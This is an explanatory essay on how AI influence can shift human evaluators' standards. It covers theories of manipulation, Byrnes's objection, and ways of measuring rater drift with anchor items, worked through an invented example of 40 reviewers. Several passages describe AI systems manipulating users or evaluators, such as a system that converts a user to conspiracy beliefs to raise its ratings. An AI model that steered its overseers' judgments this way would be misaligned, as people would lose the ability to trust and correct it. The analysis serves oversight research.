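# Was the judge convinced or swayed? Testing how a change in human judgment came about

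## Why the cause of a changed judgment matters

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, rely on people to tell them which outputs are good. A person who grades, compares or approves outputs is an evaluator, or judge. Developers commonly train LLMs using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which evaluators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the LLM until its answers score well on that prediction. After training, organisations use human judgment as a check, releasing a summary or a piece of code only once an evaluator has approved it. In both cases, the result depends on the evaluator's standard, meaning what the evaluator looks for, how much each feature counts, and how much is enough for approval.

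Evaluators increasingly use AI help because the outputs they judge have become harder for a person to check alone. The form of that help affects their judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that an AI fact-checking assistant made human raters more accurate, but that they relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and labels. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Factual claims have a right answer, so this over-reliance shows up in the error rate. A reviewer's standards are harder to check, because no answer key sets how much weight to give sourcing or clarity. A change in that weight can easily be mistaken for the result of experience.

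The change can also feed back into the system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. A milder problem can arise without manipulation, when evaluators come to prefer whatever the system already produces and the next round of training reinforces it. Gains from tuning a system to last year's standards may also disappear when those standards change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) examines this possibility for AI-generated research ideas.

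### Grading changes the criteria

People's standards would change even if no AI system influenced them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave this effect its usual name, criteria drift, in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for LLM outputs, and watched nine practitioners think aloud while using it for up to 40 minutes each. The participants judged how well a model had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were only by grading.

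The criteria drifted because participants added new ones when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and because they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants initially failed any output unless everything the model extracted was a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

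Adding a criterion after an unforeseen failure looks like learning, but the reason for relaxing the proper-noun rule is less clear. The two participants may have realised that the strict version rejected useful answers, or they may have got used to the model's output and lowered their standards to match. Their grades would look the same in both cases, and the study was not designed to distinguish the two explanations. Grades can also hide drift. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer believing that it was bad.

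A single short session with nine volunteers cannot show how people's standards change over months. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were fitting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as scripts come in. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a later paper that presents a system for LLM-based scoring, starts from the same observation, that people discover their criteria by working through outputs.

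In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged chatbot answers in three rounds, held in separate months. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to count them, and gave credit for a long list even when the sources were irrelevant or did not open. Over the first two rounds they grew more familiar with the criteria without clearly becoming more accurate. This evidence is thin. All three evaluators came from the research team, and the tasks and forms changed between rounds. The team also had to drop the citation criteria from the first round because of a mistake in preparing the materials, and that omission alone could explain part of the later interest in references. Still, an evaluator could plausibly start to care about a new criterion and apply it badly.

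A change in an evaluator's standard may be a refinement, which makes the evaluator better at telling good outputs from bad, or a corruption, which makes the evaluator worse at it. Developers need to know which, because the two call for opposite responses. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral judgments that shift over time, proposes that an AI system should follow legitimate changes and that developers might want to ignore illegitimate ones. Freezing everyone's standard at its starting point would avoid illegitimate changes but also block legitimate ones. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* treats blocking legitimate value change as an error, along with causing value change illegitimately. Knowing that a standard has changed does not show which kind of change it was. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift,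 learning, reflection and volition as ways in which preferences change, and only some of these leave a person better informed.

### Why approval is not enough

The obvious way to sort good changes of mind from bad ones is an endorsement test, in which the evaluator says afterwards whether they approve of the change. The test is easy to run, and it leaves the authority with the evaluator, so no outsider has to decide what the evaluator ought to value.

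The best-known version comes from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer people without restricting them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein held that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends this criterion and acknowledges its limits. The criterion works well when people had a clear aim before the nudge. For example, text message reminders easily meet it if they help a forgetful heart patient who wants to take his pills and is glad to be reminded.

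Another example is Thomas, who is seriously ill and cannot decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing how much he stands to lose without it, and Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation, stressing how much he stands to lose by having it, and Thomas agrees again. Sunstein argues that Thomas will think himself better off in both worlds. Since he would approve of whichever advice he received, his approval cannot show which advice was good.

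An evaluator whose standard has changed is in the same position as Thomas. A reviewer who has come to care more about sourcing will find their old grades careless. If the same reviewer had come to care less about sourcing, the old grades would seem pedantic. In both cases, the reviewer judges the change by the standard it produced, and so approves of it.

Deferring to the earlier self does not solve this problem, as a small formal example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. An AI system can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing. The original Bob rates the first exposure at −100, and the converted Bob rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, its best policy over any period longer than two steps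 is to convert him. If the system follows Bob's initial preferences instead, the original Bob is protected, but a Bob who starts out as a believer will be shown conspiracy theories forever. Applied to evaluators, the same rule would discount anything the participants in the EvalGen study learned by grading.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either tolerates undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They also observe that if we keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change only the story, the influence may start to look desirable. Whether influence is desirable must therefore depend on something other than the preferences before and after it, and the natural candidate is how the change came about.

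Endorsement is still a useful test because, as Sunstein notes, a nudge fails it if the person nudged dislikes the result. Regret is much stronger evidence than approval, which counts for little. If a reviewer reports having been worn down by an assistant's constant remarks, the organisation has learned something important. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the worry to life-changing decisions and call the criterion indeterminate where people might be happy whichever option they chose. More recent proposals tend to keep endorsement and add other conditions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask that changes in people's values be reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation. The last two conditions concern how the change happened.

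### Judging a change by how it happened

A process test judges a change of mind by its cause. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), an early statement of this idea for AI, argues that even a preference people approve of may have formed in the wrong way, because "the ends do not always justify the means". That paper concerns people's own wishes about how their preferences form. The test for evaluators can be narrower, checking only whether they responded to reasons that bear on the question.

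An argument-driven shift is a change in judgment that happened because the person took in reasons bearing on the question, and that would have differed had the reasons differed. An influence-driven shift is a change caused by something other than the offered reasons, such as wording, repetition, social pressure or unearned trust. Replacing the reasons with bad ones should shrink or eliminate an argument-driven shift but leave an influence-driven one in place.

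How people came to a new standard matters because usually nobody can directly check whether the standard is better. If reasons moved a group of reviewers, their new agreement is some evidence that the reasons are good, and a stronger counterargument could move them back. If wording moved them, the same wording would have led them to the opposite standard, so their agreement is not evidence of the new standard's merits, and the next assistant, with other leanings, could move them again. A process test can't show that the new standard is better, since good reasoning from misleading evidence can lead to a worse standard and a slogan can happen to lead to a better one. The cause of the change matters more when the standard is passed on, as when experienced evaluators train new ones. It also matters more in debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks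 the winner, because that method depends on judges who follow the better argument.

Researchers have no generally accepted way to distinguish the two kinds of shift. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often contrast manipulation, which gets someone to serve a goal without full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which works through honest and rational arguments. They call the distinction "contentious" in practice, because researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and philosophers have rival accounts of what manipulation is. Their description of rational persuasion also requires that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs", which reintroduces the endorsement test.

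Even with an agreed definition, few real changes in judgment would come entirely from reasons or entirely from other influences. Arguments always come in some wording, from a source that people trust to some degree, and often more than once. So the useful question is usually how much of the change the reasons account for. The shares can add up to more than the whole. For example, a tired reviewer may notice a good argument only because it was repeated, and then removing either the argument or the repetition would remove most of the change.

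### The reviewer example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An organisation employs 40 reviewers to approve or reject research summaries written by an AI system. Each reviewer rates how much thorough sourcing should count toward approval, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as anything could). After three months of working with an AI assistant that favours thorough sourcing, the reviewers weigh sourcing more heavily than they did at the start. The person in charge of the team must decide whether to keep this new standard and whether to let the developer train on grades that reflect it.

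Sourcing suits the purpose because people can care about it for good or bad reasons. A reader can check a claim that has a source, and a reviewer who learns this from the assistant has learned something true. But references also look reassuring even if nobody opens them. Research on real users supports both readings. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of LLMs that search the web, estimated how different kinds of citation affected which answers users preferred. Citations that supported the claim raised preference (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These users seem to have rewarded the presence of citations with little regard to their content.

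*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found more discerning judges. In two sets of preference data, people favoured answers with fewer but more diverse citations, and in at least one set they marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. So if the 40 reviewers now give more weight to sourcing, they could have become more like these judges or more like the users in *Search Arena*. The person in charge could not learn which by surveying the reviewers on whether they are happy with their new standard, since they would have reason to say yes in either case.

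## What counts as being moved by reasons

To find out whether the 40 reviewers changed their standard for good reasons, the person in charge needs a criterion. Philosophers have mostly worked on the opposite question of what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), distinguishes identifying manipulation from judging when it is wrong. A process test only has to identify manipulation, because an organisation can decide not to rely on a grade without blaming anyone.

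Noggle opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X rather than Y but has failed to persuade her with reasons. Irving might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Some accounts define manipulation by what the influencer does or intends, and others by how the person influenced arrived at the new view.

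### Accounts that look at the influencer

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) starts from a broad description of manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so a definition has to add what sets manipulation apart.

Manipulation is often said to bypass reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this definition is too narrow. In the entry's example, none of the tactics Irving uses to influence Tonya bypasses her reasoning completely. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) instead defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. A subliminal advertisement clearly meets this definition, a deer-crossing sign clearly doesn't, and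 a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is borderline.

Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open, since how much deliberation is enough depends on the question. This is a drawback for a tester, because two people could watch the same reviewer and disagree about whether a few seconds' thought was enough. The definition also fits some parts of a standard badly. Sunstein concedes that some judgments, such as an attraction to a food, are properly automatic, and that someone might manipulate them with vivid pictures even though they never called for deliberation. A reviewer's immediate sense that a sentence reads clearly may be one of these.

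Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and a patient could easily miss the effect of the wording. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and they still look like manipulation. To fix this, Radim Belohrad requires only that the influencer's intention be hidden. Even so, an AI assistant that openly favours sourcing could wear reviewers down without hiding anything.

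An assistant must word its comments somehow, but that does not excuse choosing wording for its power to sway. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that deliberately choosing a presentation cannot be manipulative, because every presentation pushes people in some direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

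Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her more frightened of something than he thinks it deserves. This covers open tactics such as guilt trips, as well as deception. On this account, a sincere crank does not manipulate anyone, however badly the listeners end up reasoning, because he is trying to give them what he takes to be a correct belief.

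*Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that this view explains many standard cases and survives the counterexamples to hidden influence, but argues that it still fails. Michael Klenk, a philosopher who has written on manipulation by online systems, instead proposes that manipulators are careless: they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person the relevant reasons. They need not hide anything or want anyone to make a mistake.

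Klenk's criterion is the easiest of these to apply to an AI assistant, because it avoids the disputed question of whether such a system has intentions or takes anything to be a norm of belief. A tester can ask instead what the system's training rewarded. If it rewarded agreement from users regardless of how the system won it, the system is careless in roughly Klenk's sense. That finding would not show how the reviewers came to change their judgment, since a careless assistant can still produce excellent arguments and the reviewers may have followed them.

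### Accounts that look at the person influenced

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of reasons-responsiveness in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. They look at the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, and ask whether the person, with the same mechanism operating, would have recognised good reasons to act differently and whether those reasons could have changed the action. They call recognising reasons receptivity and acting on them reactivity, and they want receptivity to follow an understandable pattern.

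Receptivity and reactivity both apply to a reviewer's standard. A reviewer who admits that a counterargument is strong but keeps grading as before is receptive but not reactive. A reviewer who would care less about sourcing after seeing one irrelevant reference, but not after seeing a hundred, shows no understandable pattern. The idea of an argument-driven shift applies reasons-responsiveness to a single change of mind.

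Under Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a person knows a claim only if they would not have believed it if it had been false and they had used the same method to decide whether it was true. Nozick's example of a grandmother shows why the method has to stay the same. She sees that her visiting grandson is well, but had he been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because her method was to look at him, and that would have revealed an illness.

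Nozick adds a companion condition, that if the claim were true the method would lead the person to believe it. Together the two conditions describe a truth-tracking process, one that tends to lead to a conclusion when it is true and away from it when it is false. The idea can also be put in terms of probability:

odds that the claim is true, after learning that someone accepted it = odds before × (chance of acceptance if true ÷ chance of acceptance if false)

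Suppose a method leads people to accept a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Learning that someone accepted the claim by this method should multiply the odds that the claim is true by four. If both figures are 80%, that person's acceptance is no evidence either way. If 40 reviewers all heard the same arguments from the same assistant, their agreement should not be counted as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

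Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a criterion for changes in values. She asks how far the person determined the process themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, and listens for weeks until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Finley acquires the taste from a recommendation algorithm, a case Ammann considers neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

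Daniel's case shows why a test for values may need more than arguments. He could not have said in advance what is good about jazz because he had to experience it to find out. Ammann uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's term "proleptic reasons" for reasons like his, which rest on a value the person only partly grasps. A reviewer who starts opening references out of curiosity and gradually learns what they are good for resembles Daniel. But freedom to stop is an imperfect guide, since a person can freely follow a bad argument to the end, and someone who takes medication for depression may welcome a change they did not steer. Ammann herself offers self-determination as a starting point for a fuller account.

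### Four cases

These accounts are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same cases. In each of the invented cases below, a reviewer comes to believe something that leads them to weigh sourcing more heavily.

- **A flatterer's sound proof.** A flatterer praises the reviewer's judgment and then proves that adding an accurate citation never reduces what a reader can check and sometimes increases it. The reviewer checks every step. The flatterer only wants agreement, and would have used a bad argument if it had worked better.
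- **True facts selected to mislead.** Someone shows the reviewer a list of poorly sourced summaries that turned out to be wrong. Every entry is accurate, but the list leaves out just as many well-sourced summaries that were also wrong. The reviewer concludes that the well-sourced summaries in this collection contain fewer errors, which is false.
- **A repeated slogan that happens to be true.** An assistant repeats "sources prevent mistakes" until the reviewer believes it. The assistant would have repeated the opposite slogan just as readily, and the reviewer never considers why either might be true.
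- **An expert's bare word.** A fact-checker with a long record of being right says that statistics without a source are often wrong, and gives no explanation. The reviewer knows her record and believes her.

A pass in the table means that the account finds nothing wrong with how the reviewer came to the belief.

| Account and its question | Flatterer's proof | Selected true facts | Repeated true slogan | Expert's bare word |
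|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein: did the influence engage reflection enough? | Pass | Probably fail: the presentation was unfair | Fail | Pass, if her record justifies quick trust |
| Noggle: did the influencer avoid aiming at a faulty mental state? | Pass for the proof, fail for insincere praise | Fail | Depends on what the influencer was aiming at | Pass, if she is sincere |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: was the influence open? | Pass for the proof; the praise may work unnoticed | Fail, if the omission is hard to discover | Depends: the repetition is obvious, its effect may not be | Pass |
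| Klenk: did the influencer care about revealing reasons? | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends on why she gave no explanation |
| Fischer and Ravizza: would different reasons have made a difference? | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass, if a bad record would have ended the trust |
| Nozick: would the method have avoided the belief had it been false? | Pass, if the reviewer would have caught a flawed proof | Fail | Fail | Pass, if she would have said otherwise |
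| Ammann: could the reviewer steer the process? | Pass | Depends on access to the missing facts | Depends on whether the reviewer could switch it off | Pass |

The flatterer's proof shows that how an influencer behaves is a separate question from how the reviewer reasons. On Klenk's account, the flatterer manipulates because he did not care whether his method revealed any reasons. Yet the reviewer checked the proof and believed its conclusion because the proof was sound. If the person in charge of the 40 reviewers judged changes by whether the influencer cared about revealing reasons, they would discard a standard that the reviewers had adopted for a good reason.

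Nozick's condition is hard to apply to a strict proof because a theorem could not have been false, so we can't usefully ask what the reviewer would have believed if it were. Nozick leaves such cases to his companion condition. A tester can instead ask whether the reviewer would have accepted a proof of the same length and style that contained an error.

The case of the selected facts distinguishes the two accounts that matter most for testing. The reviewer responds to reasons, because they would have drawn the opposite conclusion if the list had shown errors in the well-sourced summaries instead. This makes the change an argument-driven shift. The process still leads to a false belief, because whoever compiled the list controlled which reasons the reviewer saw. Sunstein holds that simply informing people is rarely manipulation, but he makes an exception for a disclosure that focuses attention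 on one aspect of a situation and makes it seem more important than it is.

The reverse case is taking an expert's word. The reviewer hears no argument about statistics, but the process tracks the truth if the fact-checker would have said something different had the facts been different. She has earned the reviewer's trust, and her record is itself a reason to believe her. The slogan neither tracks the truth nor comes with a reason to believe it. Setting aside whether repetition can ever be evidence, the slogan is true only by luck, since the reviewer would have absorbed its opposite in the same way.

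A tester therefore has to ask separately whether a judge was moved by arguments and whether the process that moved the judge tracks the truth. The reviewers' assistant favours thorough sourcing, so it may have given them only arguments for it. If every argument was accurate and the reviewers weighed each one fairly, they would pass a test of reasons-responsiveness, but they could still have ended up giving sourcing too much weight. To find out, a tester would have to check which arguments the assistant offered and which it left out, or run an experiment in which someone argues for a conclusion known to be false.

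### When a standard has no agreed truth

Sensitivity applies only to claims that are true or false. "Well-sourced summaries contain fewer errors" is such a claim, but "sourcing should count for more than clarity" may not be. Many changes in a standard involve both kinds of claim, because a reviewer who learns something about errors then decides how much errors matter. The truth-tracking test can be used unchanged on the factual part, but the rest needs a substitute for truth.

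One substitute is predictive success. The organisation can check whether the summaries that reviewers approve under the new standard later need fewer corrections than those they would have approved under the old one. Nozick's question then becomes whether the reviewers would have adopted the new standard even if it had predicted corrections no better. The tester can measure this, but it reduces the standard's purposes to a single outcome. A summary can be dull, or have a misleading emphasis that no reader reports, and neither fault would lead to a correction. Choosing the outcome is also a judgment about what matters, and if the assistant influenced that choice too, the test will be biased towards the assistant's standard.

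Another test is consistency with fixed cases. People who disagree about sourcing may still agree that a reviewer should reject a summary with invented references and approve a clear, accurate summary that lacks one minor citation. A new standard is suspect if it reverses such verdicts without explanation. Courts reason in a similar way when they compare a new ruling with settled cases. But two opposed standards can agree on every fixed case if no case requires a choice between sourcing and clarity. And when people have good reason to change their minds about the fixed cases, the improvement counts as an error under this test. The EvalGen participants who relaxed their proper-noun rule would fail it if their earlier grades were the fixed cases, whether or not they were right to relax the rule.

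Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, lists dozens of other signs of good reasoning in *Legitimate Deliberation*. For example, the reasoning withstands attempts to disprove it, several independent lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion, and nobody can produce an equally good argument for the opposite. Another sign is that the method works in many other cases. An organisation could check this by giving reviewers and their assistant factual questions with known answers and, if they do well, extending some trust to their judgments about standards. But success on the factual questions is only indirect evidence, because the assistant may be reliable about facts and one-sided about sourcing.

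Whichever of these substitutes is used, passing shows that a reviewer tracked the substitute, so someone who rejects the substitute can reasonably reject the verdict. The person in charge should therefore choose the substitute before seeing the results, ideally with the agreement of both supporters and opponents of the new standard.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems with brain-like motivations, doubts that there is a principled distinction between good advice and manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that what people want is partly unsettled and open to influence. Good advice and manipulation both change what they want. If people have no fixed set of goals, we can't say that advice brings them closer to their real goals and manipulation takes them further away.

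Byrnes also explains why the distinction feels obvious anyway. We picture a person's will as having no causes, and we say that someone has been manipulated when we trace their action back to another person's will instead. But every desire has causes, and the better an observer can predict people, the harder it becomes to say which of their choices are their own. We also tend to say "counsel" for influence we like and "manipulation" for influence we don't, which is why *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has "influence" in its title rather than "manipulate".

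Byrnes finds no adequate definition in the AI alignment literature. Max Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI system for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the system done nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want. A system could offer information without steering people towards any particular conclusion, but Byrnes thinks a system that doesn't aim for people to understand will explain difficult things badly. A system could also learn from human judgments which kinds of influence are acceptable, but its influence can change those judgments over time.

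Harms replied that Byrnes had treated two kinds of goal as one. When Harms learned on his way home one evening that an accident had closed the road, he took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. Facts can change instrumental goals, such as which route to take, without changing the terminal goals they serve. Byrnes accepted that he may have overstated his point, though he still saw no way to build the distinction into the kind of AI system he studies. The distinction helps a reviewer a good deal. If someone who wants accurate summaries changes a plan after learning that sources help catch errors, others can check that reason. The difficulty remains when the aim itself changes, and Harms agrees that facts alone can cause this. He worries about an AI system that changes his values by telling him a series of true things.

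Demski's reply draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, on which people should defer to their own future opinions. If P is someone's present degree of belief, and they learn that they will later believe a claim to degree r, their present belief should match:

P(claim | my later belief in the claim = r) = r

The principle has clear exceptions. People expect to forget what they had for lunch, and they don't defer to the opinions they will hold when drunk. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if one would defer to its results. Many people avoid heroin on these grounds, although they expect they would enjoy it and want more. Demski's criterion improves on the endorsement test because the person judges the process before it changes them. But he doesn't offer a complete account of which processes are legitimate, and he expects the answer to be as complicated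 as human values. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* added that people's ideas of legitimacy also conflict, and that different ways of resolving the conflict could lead to different values. The choice of process then has the same indeterminacy that Byrnes described.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a workable notion of non-manipulation probably exists even if nobody can state it yet. He reasoned that a general problem-solver breaks problems into parts, and would fail if the process working on one part kept overwriting the goals of the others. Byrnes answered that people don't think in such separate modules. Someone drying a sweater to wear that evening keeps the evening in mind throughout. Wentworth admitted that his argument doesn't establish what the notion is, so a tester could not use the argument even if it is correct.

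Other commenters defended the distinction on more practical grounds. One pointed to consent, since people agree to therapy or coaching that they expect to change them. Another replied that consent is only a prediction that the changes will be welcome, and that some clients later feel manipulated by the therapist they chose. A third accepted that the line is blurred but thought people could draw it well enough case by case, particularly if they could ask an honest AI system about its borderline tactics. But a capable system could steer people towards its preferred outcome using only methods they would not recognise as manipulation.

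The most useful reply for a tester is that where honest advice leads depends on what the listener cares about. A manipulator who wants a world full of pink ponies will instead adapt the arguments until everyone, including people who hate horses, agrees. The reply's author acknowledges that good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer, as a sound proof does. So it would not be strong evidence of manipulation if all 40 reviewers had moved in the same direction. It would be more worrying if reviewers whose summaries serve specialists, who know the literature, had moved exactly as far as those whose summaries serve the general public, even though the arguments for sourcing apply to the two groups with different force.

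Byrnes is looking for a definition that would hold up against an AI system far more capable than the people it advises, and none of these replies supplies one. The reviewers' manager has a smaller task and can vary the reasons to see whether the judgments change with them. Byrnes's objection still applies in two ways. If the reviewers' aims were unsettled at the start, there may be no fact for a test to discover about how much weight sourcing deserves. And a manager who likes thorough sourcing will be inclined to call the change learning. As a precaution, the manager can write down, before looking at the results, what evidence would count as learning if the assistant had favoured brevity and the reviewers had come to care less about sources, and then hold the actual change to the same standard.

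## Measuring what moved in the standard

Before looking for a cause, the person in charge has to establish that the reviewers' standard changed, and in what respect. The reviewers' own ratings of how much sourcing should count are weak evidence, because a reviewer can say that sourcing matters more and still approve the same summaries as before. The grades are better evidence, and they can change in three ways.

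Leniency is how readily an evaluator approves anything, so a reviewer who becomes more lenient approves more summaries of every kind. The relative weight of the criteria is how much each feature counts compared with the others. A reviewer who shifts weight from clarity to sourcing will approve some summaries they used to reject and reject some they used to approve, perhaps without changing the total number approved. Discrimination is how well an evaluator tells good items from bad. It improves when the reviewer approves more of the sound summaries, fewer of the flawed ones, or both.

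An organisation can compensate for a change in leniency by raising or lowering the grade required for approval. It can't do the same for a loss of discrimination, because the grades then contain less information about which summaries are sound. A change in weights may be good or bad depending on what the criteria are for.

### Grading the same item twice

If approvals rise over three months, either the reviewers changed or the summaries got better. These explanations are hard to separate without anchor items, which are unchanged items that an evaluator grades again later. A different grade on an anchor item shows that the grader has changed. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in fortnightly batches. The batch accounted for 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised the figure to 16.2%. A team that swapped a few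 strict reviewers for lenient ones could therefore see scores jump even though no reviewer's standard had changed. The researchers could adjust for lasting differences between reviewers, but they had to assume that the reviewers' standards did not drift together, because a shared drift would look the same as a change in the agent.

Examination boards face the same problem when they reuse essay questions. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe the usual check, in which graders at a later sitting rescore some answers from an earlier one. They warn that the choice of answers can by itself make graders seem more lenient, stricter or unchanged. Suppose the possible grades are 1 and 2, and a grader rescores answers by flipping a coin. If 90% of the selected answers first got a 2, their average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the grader seems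 to have become stricter. If 80% first got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same grader seems to have become more lenient. Real graders are more consistent than this, but answers chosen for their extreme first grades still tend to get more moderate ones later.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to have some answers graded twice at the first sitting. The examiners then take all the answers that first received, say, a 2, and compare their second grades from that sitting with their grades from the later one. They count only a difference between these two sets of grades as drift.

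The reviewers' manager can mostly avoid the problem by choosing anchors based on how they were made, regardless of their grades. An editor could verify that some summaries are sound, plant errors in others, and give half of each group thorough sourcing and the other half thin. Greater leniency would then raise approval of all four kinds. A heavier weight on sourcing would raise approval of the thoroughly sourced summaries relative to the thinly sourced ones, and better discrimination would widen the gap in approval between sound and flawed summaries. If every anchor had thorough sourcing, a change in the weight on sourcing would look like a change in leniency.

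The anchors should be hidden among ordinary work and spread over many sessions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators each label 80 hidden repeats. One kept 61 of the labels and the other kept 67. Few of the changes involved the label "annoying", but the second annotator's use of that label on text from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another labelled on a different day, and was flat within each batch. Anchors confined to a single session would miss this kind of jump.

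### One idea, graded twice by 63 researchers

For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, which served as an anchor, came from a published paper close to the participant's field and was the same in both waves. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and also rated it on eight criteria, including originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

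The repeated idea's overall score rose by 0.44 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Since the interval includes zero, the researchers may not have become more generous. Leaving out one participant with an extreme change cuts the rise to 0.31. The team tried eight ways of handling outliers. The average rose under all of them, but the rise was statistically significant under only one.

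The evidence of inconsistency is much stronger. The test-retest reliability was 0.586 (interval 0.348 to 0.759), where 1 would mean that all the researchers repeated their first scores exactly. This corresponds to a typical error of 1.585 points in a single rating. A change between two ratings contains the error of both, so the smallest individual change that exceeds noise with 95% confidence is:

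1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who gave the idea a 4 in one month and an 8 in the next might not have changed their mind about anything. Averaging across 63 people partly cancelled their errors but still left an uncertainty of more than half a point either way. If the errors on different items were independent, using ten anchors per person would reduce the smallest change detectable in one person from 4.4 points to about 1.4.

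Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the criteria had changed in importance. They inferred the weights from the scores, since the criteria people report often differ from the rules they follow. Leaving out a term for each person's general generosity and the random error, their regression was:

overall score = a + b × wave + Σ wₖ × (score on criterion k) + Σ gₖ × wave × (score on criterion k)

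Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is the change in that weight between waves. The term b captures any general rise or fall in the scores. Applicability and clarity had the largest weights, at about 0.55 each, while how far an idea departed from established ways of thinking had almost none (0.02). None of the weights changed significantly, and the team concluded that the researchers' priorities had stayed stable. That conclusion is reasonable, but the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.071, not far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and failing to detect a change does not prove there was none.

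Another weakness of the method is that the same person gives both the overall score and the criterion scores. Someone who likes an idea may rate it higher on every criterion, which makes the weights harder to estimate. The manager of the 40 reviewers could avoid this by measuring sourcing independently, for example as the share of claims with a reference that supports them, and then regressing approvals on that measure.

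Between the waves, the team tuned an LLM-based evaluator to the first-wave ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. Participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher, but their ratings of the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by more. After the team subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval includes 0.29, so the tuning may still have worked. The correction depends on one noisy pair of ratings per person, and it assumes that people's standards drift equally for published ideas and AI-generated ones.

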